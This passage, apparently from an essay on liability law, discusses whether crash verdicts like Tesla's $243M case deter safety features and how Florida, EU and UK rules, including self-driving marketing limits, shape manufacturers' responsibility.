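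Tesla predicts that manufacturers facing such verdicts will abandon safety features. The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups told the court that the verdict could discourage innovation (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). A plaintiffs' lawyers' association replied that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Both sides have a financial interest in the answer. The prediction is most plausible when courts judge features by later standards, so Florida requires juries to consider what was technically possible when the manufacturer made the car. The EU directive has a similar defence, but for software within the manufacturer's control it also considers knowledge gained after the sale.

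Manufacturers can also reduce their exposure by leaving the final decision to the user, as DJI did when it replaced its no-fly zones with warnings. The UK Act may encourage carmakers to do this. A company that sells an unsupervised system needs an authorised entity to take responsibility for it. If the company instead sells a very similar system and tells drivers to keep watching, the drivers remain criminally responsible for the driving. Rules on marketing limit this strategy. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* warns companies that they may have to reword advertising that implies a driver can lawfully stop paying attention. A manufacturer that wants the driver to remain responsible would then have to market the car as one that the driver must supervise.
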